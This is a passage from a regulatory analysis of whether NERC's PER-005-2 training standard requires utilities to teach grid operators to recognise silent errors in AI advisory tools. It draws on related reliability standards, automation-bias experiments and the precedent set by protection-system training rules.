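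R1 does not require the utility to train the planner for this work, because the work is not a real-time task and the planner is not a System Operator. R5 may apply instead. According to NERC's rationale, R5 is meant for staff who plan and assess outages and those who set operating limits. The utility must use a systematic approach to train them on "how their job function(s) impact" the tasks on the R1 list, and it can select the tasks they are involved in. A specialist who only maintains the forecasting model may fall outside this group.

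R5 is narrower than R1 because it concerns how the planner's job affects the operator's tasks. The planner should learn that an outage study built on a bad forecast can leave operators with less margin than they expect. R5 does not clearly cover recognising a bad forecast, which is a skill in the planner's own job.

Two companies objected to this mismatch in comments that NERC collected on a draft in November 2013. Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, argued that a systematic approach exists to make sure people "perform their required job tasks correctly" and is not suited to just informing them of their impact. If mistakes in support work could harm reliability, it said, support staff should have the same training as System Operators. LCRA Transmission Services, a Texas company, feared that requiring a systematic approach would demand far too much. Because the approach identifies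 every task in a position, a utility would have to analyse the whole of each support job just to explain its connection with the control room. LCRA asked NERC to drop the systematic approach for these staff and require only training on their impact.

NERC kept both the phrase and the narrow subject. R5 might cover the planner's ability to question a forecast if a systematic approach means what Portland understood it to mean. But R5 does not require a list of the planner's own tasks, and R3 does not require the utility to verify the planner's capabilities, so the narrow reading seems better. The analysis changes when the same forecast reaches a System Operator. For example, reliability coordinator operators at California ISO use a display of capacity margins, and if they act on it in real time, R1 is the relevant requirement.

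### When a new tool modifies a task

R3 gives a utility six months to verify that its operators can perform a new or modified task, so it matters whether an advisory has modified one. The standard does not define "modified". According to a note for auditors in NERC's *Draft Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, from January 2014, changes that "do not affect the task performance or knowledge requirements", such as rewording for clarification, do not modify a task.

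The note gives an example of what does not count as a modification, which does not mean that every change in performance or knowledge counts as one. The worksheet was also a draft, and it says that auditors should rely on the language of the standard. Still, it suggests that what operators do and need to know matters more than how the entry is worded.

Moving the existing test results to a new monitor would not modify the line A task. Replacing those results with an advisory's prediction probably would, because the operator takes the figure from a different source and has to know what data it used. A software update can also change what the operator needs to know, even if the screen looks the same. Suppose the vendor retrains the model, and the new version takes in outage data every hour instead of every five minutes. The operator follows the same steps, but their understanding of how far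 to trust the prediction is out of date.

PER-005-2 is also inconsistent about when the six months begin. Under part 3.1, they begin when a task is modified, but under the table of violation levels, they begin when the task list is modified. A utility that never edits its list could therefore argue that the period has not begun. Part 3.1 should prevail because it creates the duty, and a utility cannot avoid that duty merely by leaving an entry unchanged. But the yearly review of the list may not catch every modified task. "Keep line A within its limit" may still be accurate after the advisory arrives, and the utility can then reasonably say that the list needs no update. Recording the tools and steps behind each entry would make the change much easier to notice.

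### Judging the quality of real-time analysis

Two other standards deal directly with whether the results of control-room software are good enough to use. TOP-010-1(i) covers transmission operators, and IRO-018-1(i) covers reliability coordinators. Both appear to be in force. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's 2026 list includes IRO-018-1(i), and FERC's July 2025 *Information Collection Request* includes TOP-010 among the transmission standards.

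A real-time assessment evaluates the present state of the grid and what could happen if equipment failed. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must carry one out at least every 30 minutes. R3 of TOP-010-1(i) requires a transmission operator to have and use a procedure "to address the quality of analysis used in its Real-time Assessments". The procedure must contain criteria for evaluating that quality, a way of indicating that quality, and actions to deal with problems. R2 of IRO-018-1(i) imposes the same duty on reliability coordinators.

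An advisory's output can count as such analysis. The definition of a real-time assessment does not depend on a particular kind of software, and it requires the assessment to reflect known transmission outages. An assessment needs results such as the predicted loading on line A after the loss of line B. If the operator takes that prediction from the advisory, it is analysis used in the assessment. It probably is not if the operator bases the assessment on the energy management system and uses the advisory only as a check. A next-day demand forecast is even less likely to count, and neither requirement applies to balancing authorities.

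*Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), NERC's guidance on the two requirements, says a utility that uses a third party's results remains responsible for their quality, so buying the software from a vendor makes no difference. NERC expects criteria for backup tools as well as the main ones, so a utility could not leave out an advisory just because it is used only when the usual test fails.

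NERC's guidance comes close to describing failure-recognition training, but it does not settle premise 2. NERC writes that it is extremely important for System Operators and responsible support staff to "recognize when analysis tools are not performing properly and potentially producing erroneous results". In the same document, however, NERC states that guidance cannot change the scope of a requirement, and a page later it explains that utilities need not show System Operators the quality of the analysis, since support staff may monitor it instead. The rule is stricter for the quality of the incoming data, where the indication must reach the operator.

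TOP-010 and IRO-018 require somebody to judge the advisory's output, and the utility decides who in its procedure. If the System Operator has to compare the advisory's outages with the outage log, that check is real-time work that affects reliability, and leaving it out of the R1 analysis would be hard to justify. If an engineer does the checking, the operator may only have to respond to the engineer's warning. NERC expects utilities to monitor the quality around the clock and suggests calling support staff, including those on call, when a problem cannot be resolved. In a control room with no engineer on duty overnight, the first check will probably fall to the operator.

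The choice of criteria also matters, because many of NERC's examples are signs that a calculation had trouble reaching a solution, such as too many attempts, a long time since the last result or a number of failures left unsolved. A machine-learning model could satisfy all of these by producing its answer in one pass and on time, and still be wrong about line C. A utility that reused its old criteria for an advisory might therefore formally comply while detecting almost none of the advisory's errors. NERC's examples for offline study tools include verifying which equipment is in service, and that check would catch the error about line C.

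### Writing the list in general terms

A utility might try to avoid any obligation to train operators on the advisory by keeping its task list vague. If an entry reads only "maintain transmission reliability", the utility could argue that no listed task involves the advisory.

General wording does not keep an advisory out of a listed task, because a broad entry covers more work than a narrow one. If the task is "maintain transmission reliability", it includes finding threatened overloads and using whatever operators rely on to find them. A very specific entry, such as "restore line loading using the test results in the energy management system", would serve the utility better because, on its face, it excludes the advisory. But if operators have stopped using those results, the entry no longer describes what they do, and the yearly review under part 1.1.1 is the time to correct it.

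The utility's own method also limits what it can leave off its list. The NERC worksheet instructs auditors to confirm that the utility created the list by the method it documented. If that method calls for interviews with operators, the utility cannot easily omit a step that all of them described. The Department of Energy advises writing separate, specific statements and minimising vague words such as "check" and "coordinate", but a utility with a loose method will produce an imprecise list.

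General wording causes more problems in the analysis that follows. An analyst who starts from the task "maintain transmission reliability" can list "knowledge of control-room tools" as the required skill and stop there. The advisory is then part of the task, so premise 2 holds, but nobody has asked what an operator needs to know about it. Under premise 1, a utility must train for the needs that a reasonable analysis would show, and it would be hard to call an analysis reasonable if it never identified the tools operators rely on.

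## Operating a tool and recognising its errors as separate learning objectives

Premise 3 is that operators must be able to recognise the advisory's errors to do a listed task acceptably, and that training in operating the tool does not teach them to do so. At the design step, a utility's training staff might write one objective for the advisory, covering how to read the display and respond to it, and assume that operators will learn to notice errors with experience. Or they might write a separate objective for noticing errors, with its own conditions and standard.

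### What counts as acceptable performance

In the guidelines to PER-005-2, NERC explains that a performance standard describes "the desired outcome of a task". To set one, a utility asks how quickly, how accurately or to what quality the operator must do the task, or what response the customer must give. NERC joins these questions with "or", so a utility can pick the ones that suit the task. The performance standard has to be clear enough for operators to know when they have finished, and for operators and supervisors to agree on the task's purpose.

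Some standards are numbers, such as the limit on an overloaded line. Others have only a right and a wrong answer. In NERC's example, an operator handling a request to schedule a power transfer must assign all the transmission rights in line with the utility's tariff and industry standards.

The standard for line A is that its loading after the loss of line B must not exceed 1,000 MVA. The operator who accepted the advisory's figure of 940 MVA used it quickly and correctly, but the true loading was 1,060 MVA, so the operator failed the task when judged by the outcome.

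A performance standard in a training programme sets what operators have to achieve, whoever is to blame when they don't. A utility might call this unfair to an operator who had no reason to doubt the display, and disciplining that operator would be harsh. But if a careful operator does everything the training taught and the line is still over its limit, something is missing from either the training or the tool.

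NERC's overload example is less helpful here than it appears, because it begins "Given a System Operating Limit violation", so the trainee knows from the start that a limit has been exceeded and only has to fix it. In the line A case, the hard part is finding that out. A utility that copied NERC's wording could confirm that all its operators can relieve an overload without testing whether they would find one that the advisory had missed. However, the example requires the correct procedure "for the circumstances", and the circumstances include the outage of line C, whatever the display shows. A task entry such as "keep line A within its limit for the loss of line B" also plainly covers finding the problem.

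### Two objectives for line A

The table below gives a full learning objective for each kind of training. The times and pass marks are invented, and a utility would set its own.

| | Tool operation | Failure recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | On the simulator, the advisory is working normally with current data. It predicts 1,040 MVA on line A after the loss of line B and recommends a redispatch. | On the simulator, line C is out and appears in the outage log, but the advisory still treats it as available. It predicts 940 MVA and recommends nothing. No alarm sounds, and the instructor does not mention an error. |
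| Action | Open the display, compare the prediction with the limit and carry out the redispatch according to the procedure. | Notice the mismatch, stop relying on the prediction, rerun the test in the energy management system with line C out, and relieve the overload according to the procedure. |
| Standard | Start the redispatch within 5 minutes and bring the advisory's prediction to 1,000 MVA or less. | Start the rerun within 10 minutes of the log entry, bring the test result to 1,000 MVA or less, and report the error to support staff. Across ten other scenarios in which the advisory is right, reject its prediction no more than once. |

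The limit on rejections prevents a trainee from passing by distrusting everything. An operator who reran every test would catch the error about line C, but would gain nothing from the advisory and might fall behind on other work.

The two objectives also measure success differently. For tool operation, the advisory supplies both the problem and the evidence that the operator has solved it. For failure recognition, that evidence has to come from elsewhere. Suppose the operator redispatches generation so that line A carries 610 MVA and line B carries 550. With line C out, 0.7 of line B's loading would move to line A if line B failed:

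610 + (0.7 × 550) = 995 MVA

This is just within the limit. The advisory is still based on a share of 0.5, so it would predict 885 MVA. An operator who went back to it would get no useful guidance on when to stop.

An operator can meet either objective without the other. The operator who read 940 and moved on would have passed the tool operation test. An experienced operator who had never opened the advisory's menus would fail that test, but might still see 940 on a colleague's screen and say it can't be right with line C out.

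### What failure recognition adds to the knowledge required

Both objectives require the operator to know the limit on line A and the procedure for relieving an overload. Only failure recognition requires the following:

- **The inputs.** The operator must know which data the prediction uses and how often the advisory takes them in. If it updates outages once an hour, it may not yet have a line that went out 20 minutes ago.
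- **An independent source.** The outage log is one, and the meter on line C is another, since a line that is out carries no power. A second display that draws on the advisory's own data would only repeat the error.
- **The possible size of an error.** Taking line C out adds 120 MVA to the loading on line A, which is twice the 60 MVA margin on the display. With a margin of 400 MVA, a missing outage would matter much less.
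- **The fallback.** The operator must know what to use in place of the advisory, and who decides when it is fit to use again.

An operator can read 940, compare it with 1,000 and respond to a recommendation without knowing any of this.

Experienced System Operators will already know some of what they need to recognise the advisory's errors. They can rerun a test, they use the outage log every day, and they have a good sense of how the loss of one line affects another. They probably don't know when the advisory updates its outages or what its display looks like when those outages are wrong. Teaching this may take only a short lesson and two or three simulator exercises, but it has to be taught separately because a longer lesson on the menus would not cover it.

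### Announced failures, bad inputs and silent errors

How much an operator has to learn depends on how the tool fails. The table compares four ways the advisory could fail to warn of the overload on line A.

| Failure | What the display shows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced failure | A blank field, or a warning that the data are old | The display itself |
| Stale input without a warning | 940 MVA, with line C treated as available | Comparing the outages with the log |
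| Out-of-range input without a warning | 940 MVA, with the correct outages, but in a combination absent from the model's training data | Knowing what the training data covered, or rerunning the test |
| Wrong output from good inputs | 940 MVA, with nothing unusual | Rerunning the test |

Training in how to operate a tool can cover failures that the tool signals. A lesson on the display would naturally explain what a blank field means and direct the operator to the energy management system. If advisories failed only in this way, premise 3 would be weak.

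Stale input was once correct but no longer is. Out-of-range input is correct and current but describes conditions unlike those in the model's training data. For example, the developers may have trained the model on three years of records in which lines C and D were never out together. If both are out today, the model will still produce a number, which may look no different from any other. Good software can check its inputs and warn the operator in both cases, which turns them into announced failures. Without such a check, they lead to silent errors.

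A model can also be wrong when its inputs are current and ordinary. Comparing outages won't reveal the error then, and only a separate calculation will. Nobody can repeat every calculation, so the operator needs a rule for when to do it, such as rerunning the test whenever the predicted loading is within 100 MVA of the limit. That rule would have caught the prediction of 940, but it would miss a prediction of 850 when the true figure was 1,010.

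An advisory may also predict an overload that does not exist. An operator who follows it redispatches generation unnecessarily, which costs money and may load other lines more heavily. The same checks would reveal the mistake, but the operator has to apply them whether or not the advisory recommends action.

### What NERC and other bodies have advised

NERC has addressed this kind of training directly, though not in a standard. In a November 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence in real-time operations, it recommended teaching operators to "trust but verify" the output of AI tools. It also recommended extending the existing practice for a failed state estimator to AI tools.

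The comparison with the state estimator is useful because control rooms already have to plan for losing it. Operators need to know which other sources to use and whom to call, and a utility could add an advisory to the same procedure and exercises. But the comparison works best for failures that operators are alerted to. When a state estimator cannot reach a solution, the operator generally finds out. An advisory that wrongly predicts 940 MVA still produces an answer, so it gives the operator no sign that it has failed.

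Telling operators to "trust but verify" addresses this gap in principle, but it leaves out what to verify, against which source, how often and how quickly. The failure recognition objective for line A is one way to supply those details.

The white paper is not binding, but it may still affect what counts as a reasonable analysis under R1. After November 2024, a utility's training staff could less easily claim that no one in the industry had thought to train operators on the errors of AI tools.

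NERC also included a 2024 survey, but it had only 47 respondents and is a poor guide to how many control rooms rely on such tools at the end of 2026. CIGRE, an association of power-grid engineers, reported an earlier survey in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. It covered 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them grid operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. CIGRE warned that reducing human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of what AI-driven outcomes mean for operations, although it took this concern from financial markets, where AI was already widespread.

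Since then, the most relevant official advice has come from cybersecurity agencies. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies. It covers AI in the equipment that runs physical processes in any critical industry, including power. It lists the risk that operators who rely too much on AI will miss critical safety information "if the AI misses it" and lose the skills they need to work without it. The only remedy for this in the table of risks is to educate personnel on AI.

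The overload on line A fits that description almost exactly. However, the guidance is voluntary and does not interpret any NERC standard. It encourages infrastructure owners and operators to act on its principles, but a utility that did nothing would not break any reliability rule.

NERC does not appear to have added to its advice on teaching operators about AI tools. Its recent work on AI has mostly concerned the electricity that data centres use. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes a non-binding NERC guideline on how grid operators and large electricity users should communicate and control rapid changes in demand. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent FERC a proposal on computing loads in November 2026. FERC's staff raised AI tools in a 2026 report on security audits, but Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP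 Audit Findings* describes the issue as one of access under a cybersecurity standard.

### Experiments on noticing a tool's errors

If recognising a tool's errors were simply part of operating it well, people who had learned to use an aid and knew it could fail should notice when it did. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested something close to this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They recruited 24 engineering students, excluded one who did not follow instructions, and had the rest supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Participants could also check the tanks, gas flows and recent history themselves.

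All participants spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them all that it might fail and told them to cross-check it. During this training the aid worked perfectly for half the participants but missed two of ten faults for the rest. After each practice period, the experimenters told this second group how well they had detected faults.

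The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only been warned, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had also seen the aid miss faults in training. The second group had also been checking the system more often while the aid was quiet, about 19 times a minute versus 14.

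This experiment tests premise 3 more strictly than a comparison with training in tool operation alone would have. Even the less successful group knew how to find faults by hand and had heard that the aid could fail, yet most of them missed the first fault it did not report. A lesson that covered only the display would presumably have done no better.

The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the thirteenth fault, which the aid also missed. Only 22.2% of the participants who had started with just a warning failed to notice it. One real miss seems to have taught them roughly what the others had learned in training. Relying on operators to learn this way would be risky for a utility. In the simulator, a missed fault soon pushed the system into a critical state, so participants could see what had happened. But an operator who misses the overload on line A gets no such feedback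 if line B stays in service.

At the last fault, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of participants carried out the wrong repair. Having seen missed alarms in training made no difference. Bahner and colleagues noted that their group's earlier experiment had found the reverse pattern, in which practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them more watchful when the aid raised no alarm. They concluded that training should cover each function of an aid and the ways that function can fail.

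So recognising errors may involve more than one skill. The operator has to look for an unreported problem when the advisory fails to warn about line A, but has to question the advisory's instruction when it recommends a redispatch based on the wrong outages. If a utility trains its operators only on missed overloads, they might remain just as likely to accept a bad recommendation.

The experiment was small, and 18.2% is equivalent to two people out of eleven. The participants were students, not System Operators with years on the job. The aid also failed far more often in training than a utility would accept from a production tool. If a tool is wrong once in several thousand predictions, the effect of one training exercise may fade long before the next error. The results are good evidence that recognising a tool's errors is a separate skill, but they don't show how long operators would keep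 it.

A more recent study separates recognising an error from correcting it. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people which kinds of question a language model tends to fail on. In earlier work by other researchers, such teaching had not made people more accurate when they answered exam questions with a model's help. Stringham and colleagues instead measured how accurately people could predict whether the model would fail on a question, and found that the teaching improved those predictions.

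Their explanation is that a person can know that the model is probably wrong and still be unable to answer the question. Similarly, an operator in a control room might realise that 940 MVA is unreliable but not know how to get a better figure. That is why the failure recognition objective also requires the operator to rerun the test and relieve the overload. Exam questions are very different from grid operation, so this is weaker evidence than the spacecraft experiment, but it supports treating recognition as a skill that a utility can teach and test separately.

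### Leaving the checks to software or engineers

A utility might accept that somebody has to catch the advisory's errors but deny that it has to be the System Operator. TOP-010 and IRO-018 let the utility choose who judges the quality of real-time analysis, and it could choose engineers or other software.

This objection succeeds for some failure modes. Suppose software compares the advisory's outages with the log every minute and blanks the prediction when they differ. The operator can then see that the prediction has failed, and only has to know where to look instead. That is probably a better remedy than training, since even a trained operator can lose concentration on a night shift. If the utility can show that the check works, a reasonable analysis would find that operators need not make the comparison themselves.

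However, the check doesn't catch a wrong prediction made from good inputs. To catch that, the software would need a second result to compare it with. The utility could run the full test in the energy management system every ten minutes and use the advisory in between. Operators would then have less to learn, but they would still have to understand that a new prediction might go unchecked for up to ten minutes, and know what to do if an outage occurred in that time.

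By comparing a month of predictions with what happened, engineers can find problems that an operator would never see on a single shift, such as a model that has become less accurate since a new power plant opened. In its table of risks, CISA assigns this gradual loss of accuracy, called model drift, to monitoring and overreliance to education. A monthly review doesn't help an operator decide during a shift whether to believe a prediction of 940 MVA.

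SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance closes by stressing human involvement in decisions, together with failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection. The agencies evidently did not expect either people or software to be enough alone. A utility that relies on automatic checks should therefore record which failure modes they cover, because operators may still need training on the rest.

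### Failure modes that nobody can list in advance

Another objection is that a learned model can fail in ways that even its developers have not discovered. A utility probably cannot write learning objectives for failure modes it cannot list.

The failure recognition objective for line A tests whether the operator notices that a prediction conflicts with other information and then uses a better source, so it does not depend on a complete list of the ways the tool can fail. The same habit would help if the advisory had lost a meter reading or used last week's network model, as long as another source showed the discrepancy.

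Utilities can also look for patterns in past errors. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

Suppose a utility reviews 2,000 of its advisory's predictions and finds that 40 were wrong by more than 50 MVA. Of those 40 errors, 24 came within an hour of a change in outages, and the advisory made 56 good predictions in the same periods. The coverage is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. The error ratio is 24 ÷ 56, or about 0.43, which means three in ten predictions in those periods were wrong. At all other times, less than 1% were wrong. Operators could learn a simple rule from this pattern, which is to check the prediction against the test for an hour after any outage change.

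Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means the model is wrong in at least one of every three attempts. They say a lower ratio could justify teaching where the stakes are high. An overloaded transmission line seems to be such a case.

Their results also support part of the objection. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one kind did, and it accounted for 11.2%. Most errors therefore fell outside any pattern that the researchers would have taught. Automatic methods for finding the patterns also gave mixed results. As advisories improve, their remaining errors may become rarer and more scattered, leaving trainers with fewer specific warnings to give. General checking habits would then be more important but harder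 to practise realistically.

The objection therefore limits what a learning objective can contain. A utility can reasonably teach the failure modes it knows about, those a competent review would find, and how to check important results. PER-005-2 could hardly require a utility to teach failures that nobody has discovered.

### Errors that operators cannot detect on shift

Some errors give the operator no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose damage to a connector has reduced line A's limit from 1,000 to 900 MVA, but an engineer forgets to update the database that both the advisory and the energy management system use. The advisory correctly predicts 940 MVA, and a rerun of the test gives the same figure. Both systems compare it with the outdated limit of 1,000 and show no problem. The operator can do every check taught in the training and still leave the line 40 MVA over its real limit.

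A learning objective cannot sensibly require an operator to notice this, because nothing in the conditions indicates it. The remedy is for engineers to improve how limits are updated.

Operators can also lack the time to detect an error. ERCOT argues that machine-learning support can help its operators make faster decisions during critical moments. In such a moment, an operator with three minutes to act cannot complete a ten-minute check. The training could still teach operators which quick check is worth making, or when to act cautiously without one, but it could not require the full comparison.

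A utility's own choices partly determine whether its operators can detect an error. If the advisory's display doesn't show the outages behind each prediction, the operator can't compare them with the log. PER-005-2 does not specify how utilities should design their displays, but a utility could teach operators to rerun the test when the margin is small. It would be odd if a utility could avoid this training by buying a tool that showed its operators less information.

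People may not be able to learn to resist a tool's errors at all. The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid shows or recommends, affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiment offers some support for this. About a fifth of the participants who made the wrong repair had followed the diagnosis even after looking at all the information that proved it false.

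But the same experiment found that practice with missed alarms greatly reduced the number of people who overlooked the next one. Training can evidently reduce some of these errors without preventing them all. If operators still accept bad recommendations after well-designed practice, the utility has good reason to add an automatic check or stop using the advisory for that step, but not to conclude that training in how to operate the tool was enough.

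Premise 3 therefore holds for errors that an operator could find in the time available and that no other reliable check would catch. The stale outage behind the 940 MVA prediction is one such error, unless the utility has arranged for another person or program to find it first.

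## How regulators have treated the limits and failures of other equipment

A utility could still object that regulators know how to require training on the limits of equipment and did not do so in PER-005-2. Protection systems, the automatic devices that disconnect faulty equipment, are the best test of this objection. NERC once had a requirement about their limits and withdrew it, partly because it considered that PER-005-2 already covered the subject.

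### The old requirement on protection systems

When a line develops a fault, such as a short circuit, its protection system detects it and opens the circuit breakers, usually within a fraction of a second. A remedial action scheme uses similar devices to respond to wider conditions, for example by cutting a power plant's output when a particular line trips. System Operators don't trigger these devices but have to anticipate what they will do. An operator who doesn't know that losing line B will also disconnect a nearby generator will misjudge the effect on line A.

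Requirement R1 of the PRC-001 standard required transmission operators, balancing authorities and generator operators to be "familiar with the purpose and limitations of Protection System schemes" in their areas. The *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2016) asked FERC to retire PRC-001. It said that R1 did not specify which staff had to be familiar with the schemes, and that utilities didn't know whether they had to hold formal training or could just keep reference documents for staff to consult when they saw a need.

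NERC still considered the subject important and proposed to rely on formal training requirements instead. It said that standards on protection systems should set clear obligations. For plant staff who control a generator, it wrote a new standard, PER-006-1. For generator dispatchers at central dispatch centres, it relied on R6 of PER-005-2. For System Operators, it relied on the rest of PER-005-2 and on PER-003-1, which requires them to hold a NERC certificate.

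### NERC's reasoning about System Operators

NERC, which drafted PER-005-2, filed the petition in September 2016, two months after the standard took effect. The petition is therefore an early account of what NERC thought the standard required.

NERC bases its certification exams on a survey of the work that certified operators do. The exam for transmission operators covers six topics on protection and control, including how outages of protection equipment affect reliability and how to respond to alarms from special protection schemes. The exam for operators who only balance generation and demand covers five of the six. NERC took this as evidence that System Operators' real-time tasks involve protection systems. It concluded that training programmes under R1 of PER-005-2 "must thus include training on topics related to Protection Systems" and remedial action schemes.

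NERC cited a new definition of a real-time assessment, which added the functions and limitations of protection systems to the inputs that an assessment must reflect. It argued that if operators have to consider those limitations in a listed task, their training should cover them. It also wrote that a utility verifying an operator's capability under R3 must confirm that the operator understands the functions and limitations of the relevant systems.

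R1 of PER-005-2 does not mention protection systems. NERC worked out the subject of the training from the tasks, as a utility would have to do under the content reading of "systematic approach". It also concluded that operators must understand the equipment's limits as well as its purpose.

The petition is less definite about reliability coordinators, whom the old requirement did not cover. NERC wrote only that their listed tasks "may include" tasks related to protection systems. Every utility writes its own list, but NERC had not seen every transmission operator's list either, so that alone does not explain the difference in wording. NERC may have needed the stronger "must" where it was asking FERC to give up an existing requirement, which is a reason to treat the word with some caution.

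### Why PER-006-1 says "operational functionality"

PER-006-1 covers plant staff who control a generator in real time and receive operating instructions from outside the plant, such as those from a transmission operator. The generator operator must train them on the "operational functionality" of the protection systems and remedial action schemes that affect the plant's output. The standard does not cover fuel handlers, electricians or maintenance staff.

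NERC chose this phrase over "purpose and limitations" to identify the objective of the training more clearly. It covers how protection systems operate and prevent damage, and how remedial action schemes detect set conditions and respond. NERC's *Specific Training for Personnel*, the full text of PER-006-1, suggests topics such as:

- the purpose of the relays, which are the devices that detect faults
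- the zone that each protection system covers
- its communication links, and its voltage and current inputs
- the direct-current supply that it depends on
- the resulting actions, such as opening breakers or reducing the generator's output

When NERC wrote a precise training duty, it dropped the word "limitations" and suggested no topic on how a protection system fails. A utility could see this as a retreat, since the resulting training looks more like learning to operate a tool than learning to recognize when it fails.

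That reading has some merit, but the list of topics is open-ended, and several of them lead naturally to limits. A lesson on zones of protection has to explain where a relay will not respond, and a lesson on the direct-current supply would normally cover what happens when that supply is lost. NERC also kept the phrase "functions and limitations" in describing what System Operators must understand, so if NERC narrowed the duty at all, it did so for plant staff.

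### FERC's finding in Order 847

In June 2018, FERC approved PER-006-1 and the retirement of PRC-001 in Order 847, *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*. It found in paragraph 15 that PER-006-1 and the existing training standards together improve on the old requirement by ensuring that the necessary staff "are familiar with and understand the purpose and limitations of protection systems schemes". FERC kept the word "limitations" in this finding, although PER-006-1 does not contain it.

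FERC's finding is one sentence long and does not name R1 of PER-005-2 or repeat NERC's statement that training "must" include protection systems. FERC had worded the finding almost identically in its proposal, published in the Federal Register (2017). The main dispute in the order was whether owners of protection systems should have to carry out an initial study of how their settings work together.

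Certification probably helps ensure that System Operators understand protection systems, but a utility would have difficulty arguing that it does so in place of PER-005-2. The old requirement concerned the schemes in each utility's own area, and an exam taken by operators across North America can hardly test whether someone knows which generator will disconnect when line B fails. Of the standards that NERC cited, PER-005-2 is best suited to teaching this because its task list is specific to each company. If PER-005-2 did not cover the limits of protection systems, FERC would have retired the old requirement without fully replacing it for System Operators, and its finding would be hard to defend.

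### How well the precedent fits an advisory

The same reasoning can apply to an advisory. If operators rely on its predictions to keep line A within its limit, they need to understand what those predictions can and cannot show, just as they need to understand the protection on line B. The real-time assessment provides a similar link, because NERC argued from the inputs an assessment must reflect, and an advisory's prediction can be part of the analysis in that assessment.

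Utilities have several ways to distinguish the two cases.

#### An earlier duty existed

PRC-001 explicitly named protection systems, and NERC had to show that nothing would be lost. The same was true of the three older duties that FERC found still enforceable in 2010. No earlier standard required operators to know the limits of decision-support software, so PER-005-2 carries over no such duty.

This is a good reason not to treat Order 847 as a ruling on advisories. It weakens NERC's reasoning less. NERC had to write that reasoning down because of the old requirement in PRC-001, but it determined the training operators needed from the tasks they performed, and could have done the same if PRC-001 had never existed.

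#### NERC still wrote a separate standard

PER-006-1 has a purpose even if general training duties cover the limits of equipment, because NERC wrote it to cover people whom PER-005-2 had left out. R6 of PER-005-2 applies only to dispatchers at central dispatch centres, so it did not require training for staff who control a generator from inside the plant.

PER-006-1 also had to specify the subject of the training because it does not require a systematic approach to training. FERC's summary in Order 847 says that it does, but the petition page FERC cites describes R6 of PER-005-2. Without a job analysis to show what plant staff need, a requirement only to "provide training" would have left the subject undefined. The existence of a separate standard is therefore weak evidence that a systematic approach leaves out equipment limits.

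#### Protection systems have fixed settings

Suppose a relay on line B opens the breakers when the current stays above 1,500 amperes for half a second. An engineer can write down in advance when it should operate, and an operator can learn the rule. An advisory has no such rule for when it will be right, and its limits are partly statistical. It may be right about line A on Monday and wrong on Tuesday in conditions that look much the same. In the earlier example, errors were more common after a change in outages.

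A utility can teach operators a relay's exact settings, but for an advisory it may be able to teach only the conditions in which its predictions are less reliable. In the first months of use, the utility may not have enough data to teach even that. A duty to teach an advisory's limits is therefore harder to define and enforce.

The contrast is only partial, because protection systems also misoperate, meaning they trip when they should not or fail to trip when they should. In Order 847, FERC recorded NERC's view that reducing misoperations was a priority. It also recorded the claim of the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association, that human error and lack of training caused a significant share of them. Fixed settings do not guarantee correct behaviour. Misoperations were hard to predict, but nobody concluded that operators could therefore ignore protection systems.

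The case for teaching operators a tool's limits is stronger for an advisory than for a protection system, because an advisory affects the grid only through what the operator does or fails to do. A protection system acts by itself, so understanding it mainly helps the operator with planning. An operator's understanding of an advisory's limits, however, can determine whether a wrong prediction causes harm.

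#### A limitation is not the same as a failure

The most serious difficulty with the precedent is that a limitation is different from a failure. A relay that does not respond to a fault outside its zone has a limitation but is working as designed, whereas a relay with a broken circuit has failed. NERC's revised definition of a real-time assessment lists the "status or degradation" of protection systems as well as their functions and limitations, which suggests that the terms mean different things. PRC-001 also separated the two, with R1 covering familiarity with limitations and R2 requiring utilities to report and correct equipment failures. NERC replaced R2 with operating standards, not training standards.

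For an advisory, the precedent therefore gives the most support to teaching limitations that the utility can state in advance. For example, the software may take in outages only once an hour, or its training data may lack some combination of outages. An operator who knew these things would have reason to suspect the prediction of 940 MVA on line A. A wrong output from up-to-date, ordinary inputs is more like a failure, and NERC's reasoning offers less support for a duty to teach operators to detect it. The exam topics on equipment outages and alarms concern failures, but mostly ones that somebody has already noticed.

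### A rail rule that names failures

The US rules on computer-based train control, in part 236 of title 49 of the federal regulations, are much more explicit. They cover signalling equipment that can warn a train's crew and apply the brakes. The text in force in June 2026, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition, requires railroads and other employers to set up a training programme for each such product.

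The programme's steps resemble those in PER-005-2. The employer does a formal task analysis, writes procedures, identifies the additional knowledge and skill each task needs, and develops a curriculum. Staff must pass an exam before they do the work unsupervised. The employer also has to provide refresher training and evaluate the programme regularly. But the rule also requires the task analysis to include "failure scenarios and the actions expected under such scenarios".

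Further sections set out what particular groups must learn about failures:

| Staff | What the training must cover |
|---|---|
| Control office staff who issue instructions for train movements | How to control trains if the system fails, with periodic exercises or simulations |
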